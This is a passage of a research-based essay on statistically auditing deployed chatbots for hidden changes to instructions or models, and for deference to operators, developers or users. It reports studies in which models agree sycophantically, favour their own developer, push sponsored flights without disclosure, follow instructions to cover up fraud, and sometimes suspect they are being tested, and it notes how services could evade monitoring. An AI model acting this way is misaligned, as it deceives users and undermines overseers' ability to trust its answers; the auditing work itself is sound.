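The New York Times could replay old versions of Grok's instructions because xAI publishes them. Many operators keep theirs secret, so outsiders can see only the model's answers, which vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. Statistical tests can distinguish this ordinary variation from a real change in the instructions or the model.

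### Comparing two batches of answers

Levin and colleagues (2025) designed a test called Prompt Detective for companies that suspect another service of using their system prompt without permission. In *Don't Change My View*, Paul Kröger and Emilio Barkett use it to watch a chatbot for ideological steering. It works as follows:

1. The auditor writes a few questions on a topic and asks the chatbot each one several times, in two periods.
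2. An embedding model, a program that converts text into a long list of numbers (a vector), processes every answer. Answers with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The auditor averages the vectors from each period and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages, u and v. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as their directions diverge.
4. For each question, the auditor pools the answers from both periods, shuffles them, and deals them into two new groups of the original size. This gives a new similarity. The auditor repeats the shuffle many times.
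5. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a similarity as low as the real one, or lower. Below 5%, the auditor concludes that the instructions differ.

The formula for the similarity is:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| is the length of the vector u. The shuffle works because, if nothing has changed, it doesn't matter which period an answer came from, so the real split should look like any shuffled one.

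In a simple example, one question has two answers from each period, and each answer is represented by a vector of two numbers. The old answers are (4, 1) and (3, 2), and the new ones are (1, 4) and (2, 4).

| First group | Second group | Averages | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both old answers | Both new answers | (3.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 4) | 0.69 |
| (4, 1) and (1, 4) | (3, 2) and (2, 4) | (2.5, 2.5) and (2.5, 3) | 1.00 |
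| (4, 1) and (2, 4) | (3, 2) and (1, 4) | (3, 2.5) and (2, 3) | 0.96 |

Either group in each row can be labelled "old", so there are six equally likely splits. Two of them have a similarity of 0.69, so the p-value is 2/6, or 0.33. The real split is the most extreme one possible, but four answers are too few to prove a change. With two such questions, there are 6 × 6 = 36 splits and the lowest possible p-value is 2/36, or 0.056. With three questions, it is 2/216, or 0.009.

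The auditor shuffles within each question because answers about tax differ from answers about abortion. If the auditor pooled all the answers, some shuffled groups would by chance contain mostly tax answers. Those groups would have low similarities, so a real change would no longer stand out.

### A trial on ideological instructions

Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five general questions for each experiment. They then compared answers under a neutral system prompt with answers under an altered one. In the religion experiment, for example, the altered prompt told the model that it was a Christian who believed the Bible was true.

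The conspiracy experiment was meant to be harder. Each altered prompt described a believer in some theory, such as the claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and told the model to let its values guide its answers without mentioning them. The questions were about politics in general rather than the theory. In both experiments, some comparisons used the same prompt twice to measure false alarms.

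| Alteration | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | GPT-4o-mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religion | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o-mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conservative Christian version of Grok 4's real prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

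One false alarm in 23 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 22%. The rows together have 5 false alarms in 196 comparisons (2.6%), which is in line with the 5% threshold.

The 37 successes in the Grok row are weaker evidence than they look, because they are all detections of the same change, a single altered version of the prompt that Kröger and Barkett wrote by hand. They wanted to use the altered prompt behind one of Grok's 2025 scandals, but it never became public.

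All of these changes were simulated on a fixed model, with the second batch following immediately after the first and only the prompt differing. Over a few weeks, the operator of a deployed chatbot may also update the model or move it to different hardware. The 2.6% false alarm rate applies only when nothing has changed. For someone looking for ideological steering, a harmless update that sets off the test is also a false alarm, and the experiments don't measure how often that happens. The rate could be high, since Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce a detectable shift.

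The alterations were also fairly blunt, since each one gave the model a whole new belief. An operator who wanted different answers on one tax bill could write a much narrower alteration, and the 97.8% detection rate across the table may not apply to it.

### Testing for a particular instruction

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, instead tests a guess about what the hidden instruction contains. The method uses a base model, which is a language model that has learned to predict text but has not had the further training that turns it into an assistant.

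The auditor gives the base model a transcript that begins with a short description of the assistant, for instance that it loves owls. The base model then calculates how probable the chatbot's actual answer is as the next part of that transcript. The auditor repeats this with a rival description, and compares the two:

evidence for A over B = log P(answer given description A) − log P(answer given description B)

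The auditor then combines the results for many answers. If each of 30 answers is only 1.1 times as probable under description A, the 30 together are 1.1³⁰, or about 17, times as probable.

In the main experiment, Amram told Olmo 3, a small open model, that it loved owls or that it loved trains, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. The numbers had no visible connection to owls or trains. With sets of 30 sequences, the base model scored 0.96, meaning that a randomly chosen owl set had a 96% chance of ranking as more owl-like than a randomly chosen train set. Guessing would score 0.5. Amram also showed both prompts to the assistant version of Olmo, which had written the sequences, and asked which prompt had produced each one. It scored 0.61, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.68.

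The base model scored only 0.62 with a single sequence. If the sequences supply independent evidence, thirty of them should raise the score to about 0.95, so combining weak evidence from many sequences would explain the high score.

In another experiment, closer to a real audit, Amram told the model that it secretly wished to harm the user but should act helpfully because it had no opportunity to do so, and then removed every answer that looked at all suspicious. The base model still distinguished the remaining answers from those of a model without the instruction, with a score of 0.94. The two prompted classifiers scored 0.36 and 0.48.

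Prompt Detective can only show that two batches of answers differ. With Amram's method, an auditor could compare "the assistant defends its owner's political views" with "the assistant favours no political side" without any answers from before the change. Amram did not test political instructions, so nobody knows yet how well this would work.

There are also reasons to be careful with the results Amram does report:

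- **The list of guesses matters.** When Amram gave the base model six possible instructions, it picked the right one 56% of the time from 30 answers. Guessing would give 17%. But the method always picks something from the list, even if the real instruction isn't on it.
- **A vague description can win for the wrong reason.** The description "has a hidden intention" perfectly separated owl-loving answers from answers without a system prompt, although the owl prompt contained no hidden intention. Amram concludes that it mostly detected the presence of some system prompt. A description such as "serves its owner" might win in the same way against any chatbot that has instructions.
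- **Weaker instructions leave weaker traces.** When the hidden prompt described a fascination with owls or trains, or simply named a favourite, scores on Olmo's text answers fell to between 0.59 and 0.77.
- **The totals exaggerate.** A total of "17 times as probable" should not be read as odds of 17 to 1. To correct the scale, the auditor has to sample the audited model under each suspected instruction, which requires control of its prompt.

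The contrast between 0.96 and 0.61 is also a favourable example. An earlier version of the paper featured a comparison between owls and eagles, but Amram replaced it after correcting how the prompted classifiers were scored. On that comparison, the classifiers reach 0.77 and 0.76, not far below the base model's 0.84.

Even a correct match would not prove that the operator is currently using such an instruction, because training can leave the same traces as a prompt. Amram trained new copies of Olmo on the filtered answers of the secretly harmful model and ran them without the harmful prompt. The base model could still distinguish their answers from those of copies trained on ordinary answers, again with a score of 0.94.

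### Has the provider replaced the model?

Companies that sell access to a model can also change or replace the model itself, often to save money. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as another comparison of two batches. For each pair of answers to the same question, they count the positions at which both answers have the same character. They then calculate:

distance = average match within batch 1 + average match within batch 2 − 2 × average match between batches

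If answers match at 30% of positions within the first batch, 32% within the second and 28% across the two batches, the distance is 0.30 + 0.32 − 2 × 0.28 = 0.06. For two batches from the same model, it would be close to zero. As in Prompt Detective, shuffling answers between the batches can show how large a distance chance alone would produce.

In simulations with 25 questions and about 10 answers to each, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting that someone had compressed the model or added a hidden watermark to its text. Gao and colleagues then tested services that nine companies sold in the summer of 2024, all supposedly running Meta's Llama models. Of 31 endpoints (one model from one provider), 11 gave answers that differed detectably from the original model's. Gao's co-author Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, but according to the paper, no provider saw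 the research before publication.

The researchers also trained a copy of Llama further on programming examples, and the test detected a change in how it continued Wikipedia passages too. If training on code can change what a model writes about history, a change in its answers on abortion doesn't show that anyone trained it on abortion.

Providers can avoid detection by using a different model for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated a provider that sends some requests to the real model and the rest to a compressed version. When only 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, the test did no better than chance. An operator who applied a political instruction to one conversation in five might also escape detection. Asking the model to identify itself doesn't help much either, because a system prompt telling other models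 to call themselves LLaMA usually worked.

Cai and colleagues see more promise in hardware that certifies which model is running. It slowed total output by less than 3% when many users were active, but providers must agree to install it. Software tests are also improving. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a way to estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute, provided the auditor has samples from that substitute. *AgentProv* (2026) compares which software tools an AI agent chooses for the same tasks, so an auditor can look for changes in its actions as well as its text.

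Continuous monitoring of real services has found many apparent changes but few explanations. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months and recorded the probabilities that some providers disclose for the next word or word fragment. They found 37 suspected changes, including one in xAI's Grok 4, but none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked providers about some earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details.

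A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's text output. It searches for prompts on which two first words are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the model usually makes one of them more likely. An unchanged model that picks each word half the time will give the same word three times in a row on a quarter of such prompts, but will do so on all five of five prompts only about once in a thousand tries. Over 23 days, the method found lasting changes in 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public list of changes confirms one of the eight, in which the company had redirected a Mistral model to a different, larger one.

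### A thousand tests a year

Suppose an auditor questions a chatbot on 20 topics every week and tests whether its answers on each topic have changed since the previous week. That makes 1,040 tests a year. Even if the operator never changes anything, a 5% significance threshold will produce about 52 false alarms a year, or one a week. Kröger and Barkett mention this problem but did not have to solve it, because they simulated each change only once.

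The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it gives 0.05 ÷ 1,040 = 0.000048, or 1 in 20,800. The chance of any false alarm during the year is then at most 5%.

A threshold this strict also requires far more shuffles. Prompt Detective's p-value is the number of extreme shuffles divided by the total, so with 1,000 shuffles the lowest value above zero is 0.001. That is above the threshold, so only a p-value of exactly zero can raise an alarm. But an unchanged chatbot will produce a zero about once in 1,001 tests, since the real split is as likely as any of the 1,000 shuffles to have the lowest similarity. Over 1,040 tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 65% instead of 5%.

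The usual correction counts the real split as one of the shuffles:

p = (extreme shuffles + 1) ÷ (all shuffles + 1)

The p-value can never be zero, and it can reach the threshold of 1 in 20,800 only with at least 20,799 shuffles. Computers can do that quickly, but the auditor also needs enough answers to shuffle. Five questions with two answers each per period allow 6⁵ = 7,776 splits, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/7,776, or 0.00026, which is above the threshold however many shuffles are run. Three answers per period allow 20⁵ = 3.2 million splits, which is enough.

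The strict threshold also makes real changes harder to detect. It raises the critical value in the sample-size formula for grant rates from 1.96 to about 4.07, which roughly triples the number of cases needed for the same power. A test on answers would need a similar increase.

It takes less computation to keep the 5% threshold for a first screen and retest whatever it flags. If nothing has changed, about 52 topics a year will be retested. A retest threshold of 0.05 ÷ 52, or about 0.001, keeps the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5% and needs only about 1,040 shuffles. The retest must use new answers from both periods, because reusing an unlucky batch would repeat the mistake. Since the auditor can't go back and question last week's chatbot, they have to collect extra answers every week and leave them unexamined until the screen flags a topic.

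Researchers who monitor real services use strict rules. The 2025 study by Chauvin and colleagues covers about 43 years of observation across all endpoints combined, or roughly 375,000 hourly comparisons. A 5% threshold could have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms, so Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when the difference between one day and the next was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. For the text-only method, they required a shift to last at least four days. Such rules must miss some small or brief changes, but nobody can count how many without the providers' records.

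### What an alarm leaves open

A positive result from Prompt Detective means that something changed, but it doesn't show the direction of the change. Cosine similarity is the same whichever batch of answers comes first, so a shift to the right and an equal shift back to the left produce the same number. To find the direction, someone has to read or score the answers, as The New York Times did with Grok. A low p-value also doesn't mean that the change is large, because with enough answers even a trivial difference in tone will push the p-value below the threshold.

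A comparison group of questions on a neutral topic, such as cooking, can help narrow down the cause. The test may well flag changes in both the neutral and the political answers, because the effects of a typing error or some training on code spread easily to other topics, so the auditor should compare the size of the shifts. If the political answers move by twelve times their normal weekly variation and the cooking answers by twice theirs, an update that affects all topics equally is an unlikely cause. But the news could still be the cause, because a chatbot that searches the web will describe abortion law differently after a major court ruling, whatever its instructions.

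Faults in the service can also cause shifts. Chauvin and colleagues cite technical errors at Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to one Claude model. They also mention a Grok prompt edit that xAI blamed on a faulty update, in addition to those it blamed on employees. A monitor could have raised the same alarm whether an employee had acted alone, an executive had asked for the change or nobody had intended it.

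A test that raises no alarm is also hard to interpret. If an instruction affects only users or questions outside the test, the answers the auditor receives stay the same. Chauvin and colleagues also point out that a provider could recognise monitoring requests and keep its replies to them constant.

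## What can be learned by swapping the principal on purpose?

Researchers who write part of the text a language model receives can replay the same case and change only who the principal is or what it wants, without waiting for the model's operator to change something. Nobody can do this with a judge, who would remember the first decision, and it works with a model only if the operator hasn't given it a memory of earlier conversations.

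### Four versions of one case

Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to decide appeals from people refused a disability payment. The office answers to a minister named Hale, who is well known for wanting to cut the payment. Researchers give the model four versions of one appeal.

| Version | Text added to the appeal | What a changed decision measures |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None | (Point of comparison) |
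| Name | "This office reports to Minister Hale." | Deference to what the model assumes she wants |
| View | "Minister Hale thinks too many of these appeals succeed." | Deference to a stated view |
| Instruction | "Minister Hale instructs you to refuse borderline appeals." | Obedience |

A model that refuses more appeals in the instruction version is applying a directive, rightly or wrongly, so its refusals don't show what it would do if nobody had told it anything. *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) calls a model compliant if it follows a user's instruction even when its own explanation supports a different outcome. A model can comply with every instruction and still ignore hints, as a conscientious official might.

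The name and view versions keep the baseline's facts and rules and give the model no instructions, so an independent decision-maker would decide the appeal the same way as in the baseline. The name version works only if the model already knows what the principal wants, so researchers need a real, well-known principal. In the view version, researchers supply the preference themselves, which in the one-weight model means changing only the principal's view.

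They should also run the test with the minister holding the opposite view, that too few appeals succeed. If the model refuses more appeals under both views, the mention of a minister is making it stricter in general, and it isn't following her preferences.

None of the four versions can detect a preference that is always active. If the developer trained the model to refuse borderline appeals, it will refuse them in the baseline too, and adding Hale's name will change nothing.

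### Counting the flips

Researchers run 200 appeals in the baseline and view versions. The model makes the same decision both times in 162 of them. In 30 it switches from a grant to a refusal, towards Hale's view, and in 8 it switches from a refusal to a grant. The net shift towards Hale's view is (30 − 8) ÷ 200, or 11 percentage points.

McNemar's test is a way to check whether such an imbalance could be luck. It uses only the pairs in which the decision changed:

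statistic = (towards − away)² ÷ (towards + away) = (30 − 8)² ÷ 38 ≈ 12.7

If Hale's view had no effect, a flip would be equally likely to go either way, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A fair coin tossed 38 times would split at least as unevenly as 30 to 8 about once in 2,100 tries. The 95% interval for the net shift runs from about 5 to 17 points. Pairing compares each appeal with itself, which makes the estimate more precise. If there were two separate samples of 200 appeals and about half of them succeeded, the margin would be about 10 points either way instead of 6.

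The result is good evidence that the added sentence moved the model's decisions towards Hale's view, but the statistic doesn't measure the size of the effect. The same 30 and 8 flips among 2,000 appeals would also give 12.7, although the net shift would be only 1.1 percentage points.

The test also doesn't identify which appeals Hale's view decided. Models' decisions vary from run to run. Suppose replaying the unchanged baseline flips 16 appeals, 8 in each direction. About 22 of the 30 flips towards her view would then be due to the sentence, but nobody could tell which. Running every version ten times and comparing refusal rates for each appeal would narrow this down. If the 200 appeals were slight variations of ten stories, the evidence would also be weaker than 12.7 indicates, as it is when many cases come from one judge.

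A model might also move towards Hale's view because it agrees with anyone who expresses an opinion. To separate this from loyalty to her, researchers can swap in a matched principal, such as a minister of equal rank who has no authority over benefits, and attribute the same sentence to him. If 28 appeals flip towards his view and 9 away, the net shift is 9.5 points, so only 1.5 of Hale's 11 points are specific to her. If 10 flip towards his view and 9 away, the net shift is 0.5 points, so 10.5 of her points are specific to her.

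### Do models go along with whoever is speaking?

Most research on a model's general tendency to please concerns its users. Researchers call the tendency to side with the user's views sycophancy. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested for this by giving models invented user biographies followed by opinion questions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) explains that the score was how often the model's answer matched the user's view.

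That score can mix agreement with deference, because a model that leans liberal will match liberal users without being influenced by them. If each question has two possible answers, having one user from each side ask it solves this, since a model that ignores its users will then match exactly half of them. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that models also changed their answers when users disagreed.

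These experiments used models long out of date, but the scoring problem persists. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) used 4,950 prompts, each containing an opinion followed by "Don't you agree?", and counted any agreement as sycophantic. This is reasonable for comparing the characters a model plays, which was the study's purpose, but it would overstate deference.

Factual questions make it easier to rule out that a model simply shares the user's view. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which users said "I believe the answer is X" when X was wrong. Models from seven families agreed 63.7% of the time on average, with family rates ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations, and that this tendency has shown no significant trend since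 2024.

In the largest recent experiment, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each replay contained a question, an answer the model was committed to (usually its own), one line from the user and a request to answer again. The control was identical except that it left out the user's line. This baseline is needed because models sometimes change their answers without any pressure.

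Huang and Zhang used 240 moral dilemmas to compare a user who stated the opposite opinion with one who questioned the answer without offering another. The figures are the increase in verdict changes over the control, in percentage points.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion | User only questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
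| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01, so a single sycophancy score can be misleading. Only the stated opinion corresponds to the view version of the benefits appeal, which did not sway Claude Opus 5 even in close cases.

For the other models, stated opinions had a much larger effect on close dilemmas. On the ten dilemmas where Sonnet 5's own answers were most evenly split, the stated opinion changed its verdict 92 percentage points more often than the control did. But in the three models that opinions moved most, roughly half of the total effect came from dilemmas on which the model had given the same answer all 21 times. Deference is easiest to detect in close cases, but an auditor who examined only those would miss much of it.

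A changed answer can also result from independent judgement, if the user's objection leads the model to check its work. Huang and Zhang tested this with arithmetic. Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of control replies but in 70% to 91% of replies to most of the polite objections, and the great majority of those calculations reached the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 often changed its answer without showing any calculation, and it abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones when the user stated an opinion. Counting only changed answers would make both models look deferential.

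A model that resists pressure from users may still defer to other sources. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions and added a note endorsing a wrong answer. When the note credited a "verified source", seven of the models abandoned 45% to 88% of the answers they had previously got right. In a comparison on 512 questions, the open model GPT-OSS favoured the wrong answer 75.4% of the time when the note credited a source, but only 25.4% when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted both.

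Matched principals therefore need to be alike in everything except the relationship under study. A verified source differs from a user in reliability as well as identity, and a careful decision-maker should give reliable sources more weight. The gap in GPT-OSS's answers may come from misplaced trust in a label rather than loyalty.

### Do models favour the company that made them?

A rival developer is the natural matched principal for testing loyalty to a developer. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 question templates. They registered their hypotheses and method before running the experiment. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was.

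Some models give more favourable answers about everyone, and some scandals are worse than others, so Finke and Casper adjusted for both. As a simplified example, suppose Grok's answers average 0.60 on stories about xAI and 0.50 on other stories, on a scale from 0 to 1, while other companies' models average 0.45 and 0.50 on the same two sets of stories. The estimate of favouritism is (0.60 − 0.50) − (0.45 − 0.50) = 0.15, close to the actual figure for xAI.

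| Developer | Estimated favouritism | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 | +0.135 to +0.161 |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 | +0.065 to +0.099 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 | +0.031 to +0.064 |
| OpenAI | +0.036 | +0.023 to +0.048 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 | −0.015 to +0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to +0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to +0.002 |

The first four results are very unlikely to be due to chance, but the stories are real, so they differ in more than the company involved. For example, a model may have read more of its own developer's replies to critics. Adjusting for each model's training cutoff date made almost no difference. The estimates for DeepSeek and Alibaba are less certain because only about 15 stories concerned DeepSeek and about a dozen concerned Alibaba.

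For each of the four companies with a clear effect, the newest model was the least partial. Newer models may be fairer, or they may be better at recognising a test. At least 23 answers from two Claude models expressed suspicion that the story was fabricated or that the user was testing them.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner swap in *Value Leakage* by changing only the company's name. In one test, a user who is considering investing in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no difference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave slightly higher probabilities when the company was Google.

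Another user with an interesting job has an offer of a better-paid but duller one elsewhere, and asks only for research on whether interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on how employees can reshape dull jobs in 50% of its answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic. A reader couldn't detect this difference from a single answer, because the paper is relevant in both cases.

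Betley and colleagues also asked AI coding agents to choose the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all four, and the researchers shuffled the labels naming their supposed authors, so an agent that ignored the labels would choose each label 25% of the time. On mathematical proofs, Anthropic's Claude Code chose answers labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and answers labelled GPT-4o in 26%. OpenAI's Codex favoured the GPT-4o label over the Claude Opus 3 label on general questions but not on proofs.

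Both studies found that Claude models favour Anthropic somewhat and that Google's models don't favour Google. For OpenAI, one study found a small effect and the other found mostly none. Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank developers, because they designed most of the tasks by trying them on Claude models first.

Neither study can establish that a company asked for this treatment. Finke and Casper suggest that a developer may have intended it, that training may have produced it by accident, or that a model may have come to protect its developer's reputation on its own. A company's published rules help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should be even-handed on political topics, but also cautious about harming Anthropic's reputation through its own actions.

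### When the operator, the user and the law disagree

A deployed model usually answers to several parties. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes as a rule for deciding which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict. Operators normally rank above users. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that an agent following this ranking could breach its legal duty of loyalty if an operator gives it secret instructions that work against the user.

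Models don't follow the hierarchy consistently. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicting instructions about matters such as formatting. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and the rest favoured neither channel. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) inserted up to eight harmless turns between the system prompt and a conflicting user message, and models generally broke the hierarchy more often as the gap grew. An audit that uses only short conversations may therefore overstate how reliably a model obeys its operator.

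These tests measure obedience, but *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring deference. The researchers set up 23 models as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt that encouraged them to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it. Each user could take a cheap flight or a sponsored one at nearly twice the price. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user, and chose the sponsors at random each time so that a preference for particular airlines could not explain the results.

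Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. The models also recommended it more often to users who seemed wealthy, on average 64% of the time compared with 49% for poorer users. However, a model could reasonably read the operator's encouragement as a mild instruction, so some of these recommendations may reflect obedience.

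The models responded differently to explicit instructions than to hints. When Wu and colleagues told them to serve only the customer, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight in more than 90% of trials. Claude Opus 4.5, with extended reasoning off, recommended it less often whichever side it was told to serve. Researchers who tested only explicit instructions could not have predicted how these models would respond to a hint.

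In the same experiments, when models brought up a sponsored flight that the user hadn't asked about, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues think this could violate American rules on deceptive advertising.

*I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested a more direct conflict between the operator and the law. It told 16 models to protect a company's profits in a simulation that involved covering up fraud and violence. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, and seven did so systematically. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted. These results are strong evidence of obedience, but they can't show what the twelve would do if they knew only that the company cared about profits.

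A model may also break the law because it doesn't know the law. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents innocent requests that the agents could fulfil in ways that breach EU law. It also tested versions that added the relevant legal text to the system prompt, along with an order to comply with it. Because these versions added both at once, we can't tell whether any improvement comes from the information or the order. A third version with only the text would be useful.

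*Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts* (2025) built requests for illegal help from Chinese and American court judgments and put them to ten models. It also varied the user's demographic traits, so one can check whether a model is more willing to give illegal help to some users than to others.

### Cues, wording and the public product

A principal's name can affect an answer for reasons unrelated to loyalty. If Minister Hale thinks too many appeals succeed, she may have seen evidence that officials are approving weak ones, and an independent decision-maker could take that into account. Researchers can check this by giving the model the same information without mentioning the minister, for example as the finding of an anonymous review. If refusals rise just as much, the model is probably responding to the information.

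Betley and colleagues faced this problem in their question about the AI bubble, because some models took it to be about whether the named company was a good investment. So they also asked how likely it was that any company would reach human-level AI with language models, and mentioned one company only as a tag in a quoted tweet. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 still favoured Anthropic. In the grading task, the agents generally preferred the labels of more capable models, so Betley and colleagues asked for ratings of the labelled models' abilities. Those ratings did not explain the agents' choices between Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o.

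Another check is to attribute a text to the wrong author. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had four models rate identical statements with no author named, with the true author named, and with a false author named. Since the text stays the same, any difference in the ratings must come from the attribution or from random variation.

The wording of a question can affect the answer more than the principal does. Huang and Zhang asked models whether an action was wrong and, separately, whether it was acceptable. A consistent model would answer "yes" to exactly one of the two. Under pressure from users, models drifted towards "no" more often than towards "yes". In the largest shift, Sonnet 4.6's rates of "yes" to the two questions fell by a combined 26 points, so an audit using only one question would be off by about 13 points, slightly more than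 the 11-point shift in the benefits example. An auditor who asked only "Should this appeal be refused?" could mistake a drift towards "no" for independence from a minister who wants refusals.

The remedy is to ask in both directions, vary the order of the options and use several wordings, each with its own baseline. Wu and colleagues reworded their system prompt twice and found no significant change in the average rate of sponsored recommendations, though individual models could still have moved in opposite directions. Huang and Zhang repeated their comparison with new wordings on 80 new dilemmas, and the gap between the two kinds of pressure narrowed but remained clear.

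Most of these experiments used an API, whereas the public uses apps with their own system prompts, which can change the results considerably. In another of Betley and colleagues' tests, a user asks for an estimate, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentions that a good cause will receive a donation if the estimate falls on one side of a threshold. Claude models often shifted their estimates to secure the donation. Adding the system prompt from Anthropic's public app often greatly reduced this bias. An API test could therefore overstate the bias that ordinary users see or, with a different app prompt, just as easily understate it.

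Auditors can check by running a random sample of the same pairs through the app in the same week, with memory turned off. The sample has to be large because, with the flip rates in the benefits example, 50 pairs would leave a margin of error of about 12 points either way, which is too wide to distinguish an 11-point shift from none.

Auditors usually can't edit an app's system prompt, so they have to mention the principal in the user's message. The model may then treat Hale's opinion as the user's own and go along with it to please the user. Auditors can measure how much of the shift comes from trying to please the user by attributing the same opinion to the other minister, in the same place in the message.

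## Where does the comparison between officials and AI systems fail?

AI systems are easier to audit than judges because auditors can replay a case as often as they like and collect large samples quickly. Detecting a fall from 40% to 35% takes about 1,470 decisions per period. An immigration judge working at the pace of the 2018 quotas would need about two years to make that many decisions, while a chatbot could make them in an afternoon. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that AI systems are well suited to black-box audits because they are so easy to question repeatedly.

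The auditor also writes the questions, so litigants can't settle awkward cases before anyone sees them. But invented questions may differ from the ones the public asks. Suppose a chatbot favours its owner in 10% of its answers about tax policy, and one in 500 user questions is on that subject. An auditor who asked only about tax policy would find the bias quickly, but couldn't tell that it affects only one in 5,000 of the answers users receive. To work that out, the auditor needs records of ordinary use, which companies usually keep private.

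The designs that work for courts also rely on facts about officials that don't hold for software.

### The principal builds the decision-maker

A judge has views before a president appoints her, so researchers can at least ask whether her rulings later moved away from those views. A language model has no career before its developer trains it, and that training produces both its tendencies and its readiness to follow instructions, so selection and influence are hard to tell apart.

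In the one-weight model, two chatbots can reach the same total for different reasons. If the facts of a case score +1 and the owner's view is +3, a chatbot that training gave a view of +3 and that gives no weight to the owner's current wishes (w = 0) has a total of 1 + 3 = 4. A second chatbot, with a view of −2 but full weight on the owner's wishes (w = 1), also has a total of 1 + 3 = 4. If an auditor rewrites the prompt so that the owner's view is −3, the first chatbot's total stays at 4 and the second's drops to −2. The test would pass the first chatbot as independent, even if the owner had ordered the training that gave it his view.

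A president who picks judges for their opinions gets a similar result, but less reliably. A developer can test a model on 10,000 old cases and keep adjusting it until its answers look right. The president can't do this with a candidate, and the judge he picks may surprise him later, as István Stumpf surprised the Hungarian government.

Even so, developers don't fully control what they build. Musk complained about Grok's answers several times in 2025, which he would have had little reason to do if training had copied his views. Much of a model's later training depends on a grader, the program or person that scores its answers, and the grader's preferences may differ from those of the company's leaders. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo Research's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that as training goes on, models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences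 over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. An auditor who tested such a model only for loyalty to the chief executive might find very little.

### Updates replace the decision-maker

A within-decision-maker comparison needs a decision-maker who served under both principals. Many judges did, but a chatbot can keep its name while the company replaces the model behind it every few months. If a company releases a new model each time its owner's wishes change, no single model is used under both the old wishes and the new ones.

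No agreed rule determines when an updated model becomes a different decision-maker. Auditors can avoid the question by treating the model and its instructions as separate variables. If the old model is still available, they can test both the old and new models with both the old and new instructions. The invented figures below are the share of answers that favour the owner's position.

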